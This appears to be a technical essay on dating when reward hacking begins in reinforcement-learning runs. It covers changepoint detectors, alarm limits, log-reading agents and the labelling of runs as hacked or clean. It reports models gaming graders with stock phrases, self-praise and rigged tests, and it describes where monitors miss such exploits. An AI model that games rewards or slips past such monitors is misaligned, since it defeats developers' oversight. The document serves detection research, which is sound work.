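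With p₀ = 0.5%, p₁ = 5% and n = 256, the score for a step with k hacks is about 2.35k − 11.85. Five hacks give −0.1 and six give +2.2, so the total grows only when the rate is above roughly 2%. The illustrative curve passes that rate at step 61. The expected scores for steps 61 to 65 are 0.1, 1.3, 2.7, 4.1 and 5.8. They add up to 8.2 by step 64 and 14 by step 65, so an alarm with a limit of 10 goes off at step 65. It dates the onset to step 61, as a 2% threshold would.

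The break-even rate p* from the single-jump model applies here too, with p₀ and p₁ chosen in advance instead of fitted.

| Normal rate p₀ | Bad rate p₁ | Break-even rate | Hacks in 256 | Step on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 1.1% | 2.8 | 55 |
| 0.09% | 5% | 1.2% | 3.2 | 56 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 2.0% | 5.0 | 61 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 13% | 33 | 81 |

Anyone who picks p₁ = 50% because that is where hacking becomes dominant has set a threshold of 13%.

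A generalized likelihood ratio test does not require choosing p₁, because it tries every possible starting step and every possible rate after it. Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026) released software, described in *focus and focus-cpt*, that computes this test exactly for several kinds of data, including counts out of a fixed total. The computation per step grows only with the logarithm of the series length. Users can restrict the test to increases in the rate and fix p₀ if it is known.

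The test's estimate of when the change started can move later as the log grows. With p₀ fixed at 0.5% and a limit of 10 on the log-likelihood ratio, the test would raise an alarm at step 61 of the illustrative run and put the most likely start at step 53. Rerunning it on the log up to step 100 moves the most likely start to step 73, and rerunning it up to step 200 moves it to step 91. This happens because the later high rates make the early, low part of the rise look more like the normal period. A team that uses this method should record the date given at the alarm and not overwrite it later.

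Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, took a different approach and kept a probability for every possible number of steps r since the last change. When a new batch arrives, r either grows by one or resets to zero:

P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π_r × (1 − H)

P(0) ∝ H × Σ P(r) × π_r

Here π_r is the probability of the new batch, given that the last change was r steps ago and given the data since then. H is the hazard, the assumed chance of a change at any step. The method runs live and gives a probability rather than just an alarm. Like PELT in its standard form, it assumes the data between changes are independent draws at one fixed rate.

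The hazard and the prior on new rates together act as a threshold on the number of hacks in a batch. Suppose that a long clean stretch has established a rate of 0.5%, the hazard is 1/250 and all new rates are equally likely. After a change, every count from 0 to 256 then has probability 1/257. Without a change, eight hacks have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a batch with eight hacks is 84 times as probable after a change. The prior odds of a change, 1 to 249, become 0.34 to 1, a probability of 25%. With nine hacks, the probability is 71%. At a hazard of 1/1,000, nine hacks give only 38%, and it takes ten to make a change more likely than not. Adams and MacKay set the expected gap between changes to 250 for two of their datasets and 1,000 for the third. Nobody has long experience with how often exploits take off, so the hazard for a training run is mostly a guess.

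### A bend in the log-odds line

Broken-line regression suits growth better, because it allows the rate to keep rising after the change. On the log-odds scale, the model is

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × max(0, t − κ)

where q is the observed hack rate, a the flat starting level, b the slope after the bend and κ the step of the bend. For each candidate κ, a logistic regression gives the best a and b, and the κ with the highest likelihood is the onset. The fit should use the counts directly, since a batch with no hacks has no finite log-odds.

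If hacking follows a logistic curve and the detector is perfect, there is no bend to find. The log-odds rise in a straight line from step 0. A bend appears only because the observed rate has a floor, usually the detector's false-positive rate f. The rising line overtakes that floor at about

κ = m + ln(f/(1 − f))/s

This is the formula for crossing a threshold, with the false-positive rate as the threshold. On the illustrative curve, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate puts the bend near step 71, and one with a 0.1% rate puts it near step 31. This 40-step difference comes only from the detector, so bends from two recipes are comparable only if both use the same detector and it has the same error rates on each. A fitted bend will come somewhat earlier than the formula gives, because the observed rate leaves the floor gradually.

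The bend near step 31 is also an extrapolation. True hacks appear in about one batch in four at that step, which gives almost no information about growth there, so the fit extends a slope estimated from later steps. A 10% error in that slope moves the estimated onset by six steps. A plateau creates a second bend at the top, which requires either adding a third segment or leaving the plateau out of the fit. The method works badly during a run because it needs enough steps after the bend to estimate the slope.

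When the error rates are known, it is better to fit the whole curve, including the floor, and read off where it crosses any given threshold. The fit uses every batch, so its dates are much more precise than those from a first crossing. With independent rollouts, the standard error of the fitted midpoint is about 1/√(ns), or 0.2 steps on the illustrative curve. The standard error of the fitted 2% crossing is about half a step, or a little over one step if the design effect is 5.5.

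That precision depends on the rise actually being logistic. Most of the information comes from the middle of the rise, so the fit dates the early part by assuming it had the same slope. Under Reflection's growth equation, a behavior gains log-odds slowly while it is rare and quickly later. A logistic fit to such a run would put the 2% crossing at the wrong step, with a very small error bar. A broken-line fit would find a bend in this run even with a perfect detector, but the bend would reflect accelerating growth with no particular starting moment.

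### Setting alarm limits on noisy batches

If a run stays at p₀ and its rollouts are independent, the chance of a false CUSUM alarm within T steps is at most T × e^(−h). With a limit of h = 10, this chance is under 1% over 200 steps.

This limit is useless when hacks clump within prompts. In the previous section's beta-binomial model, with a 0.5% rate and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, a single prompt yields ten or more hacks in 1.8% of batches. Ten hacks score 11.6, enough to trigger an alarm on their own, so at least 97% of clean 200-step runs would have a false alarm.

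The limit can be recalculated by finding the θ above zero at which the average of e^(θz) equals 1. The bound then becomes T × e^(−θh). For independent rollouts, θ is 1. In the clumped model it is 0.136, so restoring a 1% false-alarm rate takes a limit of about 73. The higher limit delays the alarm only slightly in a fast run, from step 65 to step 70 on the illustrative curve. With a slope of 0.02, the alarm comes about 23 steps after the 2% crossing instead of 9.

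Correlation between steps has a similar effect. It can come from a curriculum that groups similar problems or from slow drift in the model's style. If values k steps apart have a correlation of φ^k, the variance of a long average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent values. This factor is about 1.9 at φ = 0.3. It is about 19 for a dashboard series smoothed with a decay of 0.9, where neighboring values have a correlation of about 0.9. A changepoint model that treats those smoothed points as independent would find many false changes, so it should be fitted to the raw counts. Romano and colleagues provide a detector for autocorrelated data.

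These corrections depend on a model of the noise. A more reliable method is to run the detector on N control runs with the flaw closed, record the highest value the alarm statistic reaches in each, and set the limit at the largest of these values. The chance that another clean run exceeds this limit is 1/(N + 1), whatever the noise looks like. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires 19 controls, which take a lot of compute for a large model. An approximation that needs fewer controls is to build artificial clean runs by drawing blocks of, say, 20 consecutive steps from a few controls. This preserves most of the correlation within each block but misses any slow drift longer than a block.

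*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging the answers, and seeds the trained model with several families of exploits. One unseeded control run produced 5 exploit answers in 76,800 samples and had no onset, but a single clean run cannot show that a rule's false-alarm rate is low.

Stopping rules can also be tested on simulated healthy runs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing platform in *EvalStop* that stops a training job when its score on a separate evaluation falls several times in a row. They considered CUSUM and Bayesian changepoint detection but chose this simpler rule because operators can understand "how many bad evals before we stop". Stopping after two consecutive declines caught 99% of the hacking jobs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught 38%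 of the hacking jobs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

The rule almost never fired when it required four or more declines. Evaluations came after every 15% of training by default, and the hacking jobs peaked 55% to 75% of the way through, so at most three evaluations were left after the peak. Any limit has to be checked against the number of observations that remain. The low false-alarm rate comes from simulated noise, and real healthy runs may produce more false alarms.

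### Changepoints in published training curves

Researchers have rarely applied changepoint models to hack rates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect hacking during training. Its table lists measures such as the distance between the trained model and its starting point, stress tests of the grader, and changes in the model's internal activations, but no changepoint method. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026) still dates onset with a threshold, which requires an exploit's rate to be at least five percentage points above its rate at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations.

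Changepoint models have been more common in studies of ordinary language-model training, where their record is mixed. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model on 100 million words and tracked when it began to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 67 categories. They dated the change in each category with two methods, a retrospective version of CUSUM and one from ruptures, a widely used Python library.

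| Pattern in the category | Categories | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preference early on | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Correct preference only later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong preference throughout | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For sentences with causative verbs, the two methods dated the change to steps 30,000 and 8,200 of a 30,800-step training run. The paper's CUSUM picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the averages before and after it. The standard version also weights each difference by the lengths of the two segments. Without that weight, a few unusual checkpoints at either end of the run can produce the largest difference, which probably explains why so many of the CUSUM dates are at step 350 or after step 20,000. Ruptures returned only five distinct dates across the categories listed, which suggests that it searched a coarse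 grid. Neither set of dates is a reliable guide to when the model learned anything.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT to an index based on fitting sigmoid curves to internal activity, using 19 public training checkpoints of the Pythia models. PELT detected a change at step 256, where the average rose from 39.6 to 66.0. The neighboring checkpoints were at steps 128 and 512, so the date is uncertain by hundreds of steps. At least one series also had a spike at step 1,000, probably from the curve fitting, and then settled between 10 and 30, below the average from before the change. A single outlier can raise the average of a whole segment, so refitting without the most extreme points is worthwhile.

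Checkpoints spaced at doubling intervals also make slow changes look sudden, because a rise that takes thousands of steps can fit between two neighboring checkpoints. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tested whether an apparent transition would still appear on a linear scale of steps. It tracked the words a small model produced and found that several statistics, including how far the word counts departed from a random (Poisson) pattern, changed together within a narrow band of steps.

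### Whether onset is abrupt at all

Changepoint models assume that something changes at a particular step, and researchers have long disputed this for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large models have, so that extrapolating from small models cannot predict them. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric could produce the sudden jump. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that accuracy and exact match jumped while measures such as per-token probability improved smoothly.

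*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example of how a benchmark result can jump without a jump in the model. If a hidden score rises smoothly and the benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a cutoff, the result goes from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the cutoff.

Later work challenged the claim that better metrics remove the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy and two continuous metrics, and all three improved only once a model's pre-training loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argued that the jumps persist under other metrics in tasks such as modular arithmetic and some translation. It also questioned the criterion for counting a result as emergent, which required the gap between the highest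 and lowest scores to be at least 100 times the median difference between successive models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) added that the dispute depends partly on what a metric shows about mastery of the task, not only on its mathematical form.

On a hack-rate curve, the result of that criterion depends on how often the rate is measured. For the illustrative run over 200 steps, the ratio is about 1,500 with a measurement at every step, 130 with one every 10 steps and 27 with one every 25, so the same smooth curve counts as "emergent" in a detailed log but not in a sparse one.

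Most of this dispute concerns models of different sizes, so it applies to a single training run only by analogy. But the cutoff mechanism does carry over. In the biography environment of Wong and colleagues, a hack needs a detail score above 0.70, and the untrained model averaged 0.30. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that training raises the average by 0.005 per step. The share above the cutoff is then 2% at step 40, 16% at step 60, 50% at step 80 and 84% at step 100. A changepoint model would find a change somewhere in the middle, even though the average detail score rises at a constant rate.

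When the hack is a clear yes-or-no act, such as rigging a test function, the metric is less likely to explain an apparent jump. Fitting both a straight line and a broken line to the log-odds, using labels from a reliable checker, and comparing the fits tests whether the slope changed. A bend at a rate well above the checker's error rate suggests that growth sped up. A straight line means the exploit was growing from the start and only became visible later.

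The speed of the rise also seems to depend more on the exploit than on the size of its reward. In the slow format run of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the rise from 20% to 30% took about as long with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0 as with the usual 0.5. This may be partly because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which cancels much of any change in scale.

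A smooth hack rate can also hide abrupt changes on individual problems. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that models go through many sudden improvements that disappear when the loss is averaged over all the data. A hack rate is likewise an average over prompts. If each problem switched abruptly from never hacked to always hacked, and the switches were spread out over the run, the hack rate could still follow a smooth logistic curve.

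*Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a separate series for each kind of exploit, which can reveal some of these switches. A separate series for each problem is harder to get from training batches. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, a problem returns only about every 62 steps, so a log can't show whether a switch within that gap was sudden. Finding out would require sampling the problem repeatedly from saved checkpoints.

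## Locating onset by reading training logs

Every method so far needs a hack rate, and nobody can calculate one without knowing what the exploit looks like. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which nobody knew to look for models mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1, though the habit may have begun earlier. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen to 2.75 times its rate before the release. One cause was a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers containing these words higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI later tracked how often the words appeared during training, but only after people had noticed the habit and knew which words to count.

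When the exploit is unknown, someone has to read the answers the model wrote during training and work out what changed.

### An agent that searches the log

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests how well a language model can locate onset by reading training logs. The researchers know which bias they planted in each CHERRL run and can hide it from whoever reads the log.

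The Reward Hacking Detection Agent, or RHDA, is a language model with tools for reading the log, running code and keeping track of hypotheses. Its copy of the log contains the step, the prompt, the model's answer, the total score and the rubric, the list of criteria for a good answer. The copy leaves out the clean reward, the bonus for the planted bias and the reference onset. The agent can therefore see which answers scored well but not why, which is about what a team facing an unplanned exploit would know.

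In one search, on the HealthBench run whose grader favored a stock closing phrase, the agent read answers from early, middle and late steps and picked out closings with "feel free" as a candidate shortcut. It counted the phrase at a range of steps to find the interval where it went from rare to common. It then read the steps in that interval closely and reported step 91, the same as the reference onset. If no candidate holds up, the agent is supposed to finish without raising an alert.

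### Results on six runs

The researchers ran RHDA with two Qwen models and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on four models. Claude Code got the same stripped logs but not RHDA's tools. The distances below are in training steps from the reference onset, which the researchers built from their twelve threshold pairs. The last column counts only the steps by which a date fell outside the onset interval. The medians and largest errors are calculated from the published dates.

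| Detector | Total distance | Median | Largest | Total outside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 6.5 | 82 | 11 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 15 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 18.5 | 104 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 14.5 | 136 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 20.5 | 180 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 31.5 | 302 | 329 |

For each method, one run accounts for a large part of the total error. The best RHDA was 82 steps off on the VerInstruct format run, but its date fell inside the onset interval, which is 142 steps wide because the exploit grew so slowly. Haiku's worst error came from the HealthBench self-praise run, where it mistook longer answers for the exploit and dated the onset to step 158 instead of 460.

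The first and third rows use the same model, so the difference in their results comes from RHDA's tools and search procedure. Most of the gap is from the VerInstruct lexical run, where RHDA was off by 16 steps and Claude Code by 104. Claude Code was closer on the format run. Six runs are too few to estimate how large RHDA's advantage would be on other runs.

Two simpler monitors did worse. They read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the model's reasoning, and judged each step separately. Neither raised an alert on any of the three HealthBench runs. A friendly closing looks normal in a medical answer, and a monitor that sees one step at a time can't compare it with answers from other steps. On the three VerInstruct runs, the monitor without access to the score was off by a total of 217 steps, and the one with access was off by 300.

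The researchers repeated the trials on four of the runs. The predicted onset had an average variance of 62 for the best RHDA (a standard deviation of about 8 steps), 43 for Claude Code with Opus, 67 with Sonnet and 184 with Haiku. For the two monitors it was about 27,000 and 14,000, or standard deviations of roughly 160 and 120 steps. The plain monitor came closest of all the detectors on the format run, 18 steps from the reference, but with that much variation the result may well be luck. Opus gave the most consistent predictions but was 180 steps early on the same run.

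An agent can also locate the onset accurately but misidentify the exploit. On the HealthBench self-praise run, RHDA with the 397B model missed the onset by only one step but described the exploit as a format template. For fixing the reward, a correct description matters more than the exact step.

### What the scores leave open

The distances measure agreement with a threshold rule, since nobody knows the true onset. The choice of rule matters most on the format run, where the shortcut had reached 20% of high-scoring answers by step 171, but the reference onset is step 301 because the rule also requires a gap between the two rewards. Measured against step 171, Opus would be 50 steps off instead of 180, and the best RHDA 212 instead of 82. Opus's total would fall to 144 and RHDA's would rise to 250, reversing their order. However, Opus had named a broader habit of padding answers with markdown,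 so its early date isn't clearly a better reading of the log.

All six test runs contained hacking. The researchers had two more runs in which no hacking emerged but did not test the detectors on them, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. This is a serious gap because an agent told to look for reward hacking may find something suspicious in any long log.

Many real exploits could also be harder to find than these, because the researchers planted only one bias per run and most of the shortcuts left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase or a fixed layout. They note that finding subtler exploits may require closer comparison of meaning, or human help.

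### Comparing only the first and last steps

An agent can recognize an exploit and still get its onset wrong. In a development trial outside the scored test, RHDA with an older model, Qwen3-235B, examined the VerInstruct lexical run. It mostly compared the first step with the last, correctly concluded that the last contained hacking, and reported that step, 631, as the onset. The reference onset is step 116.

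Comparing the first and last steps of the run shows only that the exploit emerged somewhere between them, so step 631 was the latest possible onset, not an estimate of it. Reading step 316 would have halved the range, and about ten halvings could have narrowed it to a single step. In a successful trial on the same run, RHDA with the 397B model counted phrases about empowerment across many steps, narrowed its search to where they became more common, and reported step 115.

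The researchers also limited how many tool calls the agent could make. With the lowest limits, the agent dated the VerInstruct self-praise and HealthBench tone exploits near the end of training, where a shortcut is easiest to see. Higher limits brought both dates close to the reference. On the HealthBench lexical run, extra calls did not steadily improve the estimate, because the agent also had to distinguish the planted closing from ordinary helpfulness.

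The last step can also point to the wrong exploit. In four runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the model started with two seeded exploits, and the one it produced more often emerged first. In three of those runs, the other exploit emerged 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300, apparently because the grader accepted it more often. An auditor who picked a candidate from the final answers would bracket the onset of the second exploit and miss the first.

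### What human readers agree on

In the blinded audit of 120 CHERRL answers, the five raters labelled the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here counts a disagreement between "absent" and "dominant" as worse than one between neighboring levels. The raters were not unanimous on 35 answers. In 34 of these, they split only between neighboring levels, with 16 splits between "absent" and "weak" and 18 between "weak" and "dominant".

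So readers agree on what a fully developed shortcut looks like but disagree about weak cases. Those cases are probably most common around the onset, so the date depends on who is reading. Suppose one auditor counts every trace of a shortcut, giving a rate that follows the illustrative curve, and a stricter auditor counts only half of them. The first would find a rate of 10% at step 78 and the second at step 86. If the curve's slope were 0.02, their dates would be 41 steps apart.

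The high alpha partly reflects the choice of answers. Two thirds came from well before or well after the onset, where labelling is easier, and the published alpha pools all three periods. The raters also wrote the paper and had the definition of the target shortcut in front of them. The audit therefore shows that informed readers can recognize an exploit already described to them, which is easier than finding one.

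Language models have the same difficulty. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked up the correct fix in a project's version history. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after reading a report of the flaw.

### Auditing a run by hand

An onset report in CHERRL needs three kinds of evidence: earlier steps where the shortcut is absent or weak, a region where it rises sharply, and later steps where it persists and still earns reward. Once an auditor has a candidate, they can collect the evidence in that order.

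Reading early, middle and late answers side by side can reveal a candidate. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found that comparison also helps language models: GPT-5.2's detection score rose from 45% to 63% when it saw several transcripts together instead of one at a time. Models did better when more of the transcripts were honest, so it makes sense to include plenty of early answers. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, automates the comparison by highlighting actions that are much more common in one group of transcripts than in others. It cut the reading needed to find a first confirmed exploit by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. Zhong and colleagues compared different models or sets of tasks, but early and late steps of one run could probably serve as the groups.

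A candidate description should be written as a rule that another person could apply and tested on answers not yet read, because a plausible description can be useless. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generated hypotheses about how a model's behavior changed as it trained on the board game Diplomacy. They then asked volunteers which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to help. One hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points and another lowered it by 28. Experts had judged the hypotheses written by a language-model summarizer helpful 90% of the time, but only one of the summarizer's hypotheses in the volunteer test improved accuracy.

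The auditor next counts how often the candidate shortcut appears in about 50 answers from each of ten or so evenly spaced steps, using the same prompts each time if the log allows it. A shortcut used in 2% of answers will appear about once in 50, and one used in 20% about ten times. These samples are large enough to find the region where the rate rises, but too small to date when it crosses 2%. The auditor then reads more steps, and more answers per step, between the last low count and the first high one. If the shortcut is already common at the first step, there is no clean baseline, and the auditor can report only that the behavior increased.

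An investigator can then check several later steps to see whether the behavior lasted, and compare the scores of answers with and without it on the same prompts, as OpenAI did with its goblins. A behavior that earns no reward may still be a side effect of an exploit. The Diplomacy model earned a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

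*Representational drift in a code model* (2026), which studies when the set of neurons behind a behavior settles during training, dates a threshold crossing only if at least one earlier checkpoint is below the threshold and at least two checkpoints follow the crossing. It records a crossing in the last two checkpoints as "censored", meaning no verdict. Under this rule, the agent that reported step 631 could not have given a date.

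If each answer is a long record of an agent's actions, the middle of the record needs reading as well. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 such records and found reward hacking in 314. The median first successful hack came 76% of the way through, after the agent had done legitimate work, so reading only the opening actions and the final answer would have missed it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a test of whether monitors can identify the exact commands that make up a hack.

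Developers already audit logs throughout large runs, mainly to repair environments. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), such audits led to 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of transcripts throughout training and that each one received zero reward. That figure excludes exploits the graders missed, so a flat rate of confirmed hacks is weak evidence that no new exploit emerged.

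Researchers can audit a run months later only if the log includes the model's answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends saving every rollout in full, with the separate components of its reward, so that people can investigate new questions about old runs. If a log holds only average scores and a count of known hacks, researchers can't use it to date an exploit that someone discovers after training ends.

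## Sorting runs into hacked and clean

An onset date describes one run, but someone choosing a training recipe also wants to know how often it produces a model that hacks. To estimate this, researchers usually do several runs that differ only in their seeds, label each run hacked or clean, and report the share that hacked.

A 400-step run with 256 rollouts per step contains about 100,000 answers, but they all come from one model's history, so they are weak evidence about what the recipe would do with another seed. Counting hacked runs, rather than hacked answers, avoids overstating the sample size. It also shows how hacking varies between runs, which an average can hide. An average final hack rate of 50% can come from ten runs that each hack half the time, or from five that always hack and five that never do.

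The final decision to keep or discard a model is also yes or no. Cancer researchers make a similar two-way choice when they classify a blood measurement as "high" or "low". Their guideline, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, accepts that decisions require categories but stresses that statistical analysis does not, and that using only two categories loses the most information.

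### What a yes-or-no label throws away

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the loss for two normally distributed quantities with correlation r. Splitting one of them into high and low multiplies the correlation by

e = h/√(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut at the mean, p is 0.5, h is 0.399 and e is 0.798. The split variable then explains only 64% as much of the variation as the original did, and the study loses as much statistical power as if someone had thrown away 38% of the cases. Moving the cut away from the center makes this worse. One standard deviation from the mean, the loss is equivalent to about 55% of the cases.

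Suppose a team wants to know whether the final hack rate depends on some property of the recipe, and the true correlation is 0.3. By Cohen's figures, the team needs 84 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it analyzes the rates themselves, and 133 if it first splits the runs at the mean. Deng and colleagues estimated 49 GPU-hours for a run of a 4-billion-parameter model, so the 49 extra runs would take about 2,400 GPU-hours.

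In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) simulated 50 cases in which two variables had a correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03). Splitting one variable at its median lowered the correlation to 0.21 (p = 0.15), and splitting both lowered it to 0.06 (p = 0.78). The paper also corrected Cohen's formula for the correlation after both variables are split at their means, which should be 2·arcsin(r)/π, where r is the original correlation. A researcher splits both variables when testing, for example, whether runs labelled "hacked" more often produce models labelled "misaligned".

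A label sometimes gives a stronger result than the original measurement by chance, so that doesn't justify using the label. In MacCallum and colleagues' simulations with 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.3, splitting a continuous variable raised the measured correlation in 24% of samples. They also checked 958 articles in three psychology journals. Researchers had split a continuous variable in 110 of the articles, and gave a reason in only 22 of those 110.

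Altman and Royston (2006) noted in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that when a continuous variable is split at a cutoff, two cases just either side of it count as very different, while two cases far apart on the same side count as identical. They also warned against trying several cutoffs and keeping the most convincing one, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes its confidence interval too narrow.

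Labels are also a crude measure when there are few runs. If 6 of 10 runs hack, the 95% interval for the recipe's true probability of hacking is 26% to 88%. If two recipes get ten runs each and none of the first recipe's runs hack, at least five of the second's must hack for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test.

### Ten runs under three thresholds

In the first eight of the ten illustrative runs below, the hack rate follows the same logistic curve as before, with ceiling c, midpoint m and slope s. In the other two, it stays below 1% throughout. The table gives the first whole step, within 200 steps, at which each run reaches a threshold.

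| Run | c, m, s | 2% | 10% | 50% | Rate at step 150 | Rate at step 200 | Average rate over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 80, 0.15 | 55 | 66 | 81 | 95% | 95% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.95, 95, 0.15 | 70 | 81 | 96 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.90, 110, 0.10 | 73 | 90 | 113 | 88% | 90% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.90, 130, 0.10 | 93 | 110 | 133 | 79% | 90% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.90, 185, 0.10 | 148 | 165 | 188 | 3% | 74% | 8% |
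| 6 | 0.60, 140, 0.05 | 73 | 108 | 173 | 37% | 57% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.30, 120, 0.08 | 88 | 112 | never | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| 8 | 0.08, 100, 0.08 | 87 | never | never | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| 9 and 10 | below 1% | never | never | never | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Each date comes from the formula t = m + ln(τ/(c − τ))/s. For run 6 at a 10% threshold, this gives 140 + ln(0.10/0.50)/0.05 = 140 − 32.2 = 107.8, so the first step at or above the threshold is 108. Run 8 has a ceiling of 8%, so it never reaches 10%.

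Counting the runs that crossed by a given horizon gives the number of hacked runs.

| Threshold | Hacked by step 200 | Median onset of those runs | Hacked by step 150 | Median onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| 10% | 7 | 108 | 6 | 99 |
| 50% | 6 | 123 | 4 | 104.5 |

The estimated probability of hacking therefore ranges from 40% to 80% for the same ten runs. Runs 1 to 4 are hacked and runs 9 and 10 are clean in every cell, so all of the disagreement comes from runs 5 to 8. These curves contain no sampling noise. In a real log, runs 9 and 10 might also cross 2% by chance, which happens easily when hacks cluster by prompt.

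The horizon matters most for run 5, whose hack rate is below 3% at step 150 and 74% at step 200. A shorter horizon also makes hacking appear to start earlier, because it leaves out runs that start hacking late. With the 50% threshold, the median onset among hacked runs is step 123 for a 200-step horizon and step 104.5 for a 150-step horizon.

An imperfect detector also changes the count of hacked runs. If the detector misses 40% of hacks and never flags an honest answer, runs 1 to 4 still reach an observed hack rate of 50%, at steps 94, 109, 136 and 156. Run 5 would reach it around step 211, after the horizon, and run 6 never exceeds 36%, so the count falls from 6 to 4. Lowering the threshold on the observed rate to 30% corrects for the missed hacks and restores the count to 6.

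The median onset barely moves, from step 123 to step 122.5, because the detector removes the two latest onsets and delays the other four by 13 to 23 steps. Anyone who looked only at the median would conclude that the detector made no difference.

### When the label does no harm

Cohen's figures assume a bell-shaped distribution, in which most cases lie near the middle, but hack rates are often distributed very differently. If the final rates of ten runs are 96, 94, 93, 91, 90, 88, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0%, every threshold from 1% to 88% labels the same six runs as hacked, and replacing the rates with labels loses almost no information.

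Sorting the final rates is the quickest way to check a label. At step 200, the sorted rates for the illustrative runs are 95%, 95%, 90%, 90%, 74%, 57%, 30%, 8% and two below 1%. Exactly six runs count as hacked only if the threshold is between 30% and 57%.

The loss can also be measured by squaring the correlation between the labels (1 for hacked, 0 for clean) and the final rates. In the illustration, the 50% label accounts for 88% of the variation in final rates, the 10% label for about 75% and the 2% label for about half. The 50% label accounts for the most because it separates runs that mostly ended near their ceilings from runs that mostly ended near zero, whereas the 2% label groups a run that ended at 8% with runs that ended at 95%.

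MacCallum and colleagues accept splitting a variable when there really are two kinds of case, but they insist that researchers test for this rather than assume it. One test compares the fit of a single distribution with that of a mixture model, which describes the data as coming from two overlapping distributions. Ten runs are too few for this test to be reliable, so in practice researchers have to use a sorted list instead.

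Sorting runs by their exploit rate at a single step can't identify a run whose rate is about to rise sharply. At step 150, run 5 would look like a slightly noisy clean run. Plotting the log-odds over the last 30 or so steps helps, because run 5's climb by about 0.1 per step while a clean run's stay flat. Exploits are still so rare at this point that it takes several batches to tell the difference.

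Wong and colleagues labeled runs as hacked or clean in their coding environment, where such labels work well. They trained long enough for any hacking that started to finish spreading. All ten of their runs on the standard problems hacked when there was no intervention. In medical chat, where the untrained model already hacked, they compared average hack rates instead.

In their biography results, one probe-based monitoring method lowered the hack rate by 9 percentage points, from at least 86%. Counting hacked runs would probably have given ten out of ten both with and without the monitor, which would have hidden the improvement. This would have mattered little here because the improvement was small.

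Intermediate hack rates are fairly common in other experiments. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their arithmetic game without first showing them any hacks. Two learned to hack, and the plots combine the rest into one band marked "safe". After fine-tuning on data in which about 1.2% of examples were hacks, two larger models ended with hack rates above 96%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, hacked at modest rates below 20%. Those two would count as clean under a 50% threshold but almost certainly as hacked under a 2% threshold.

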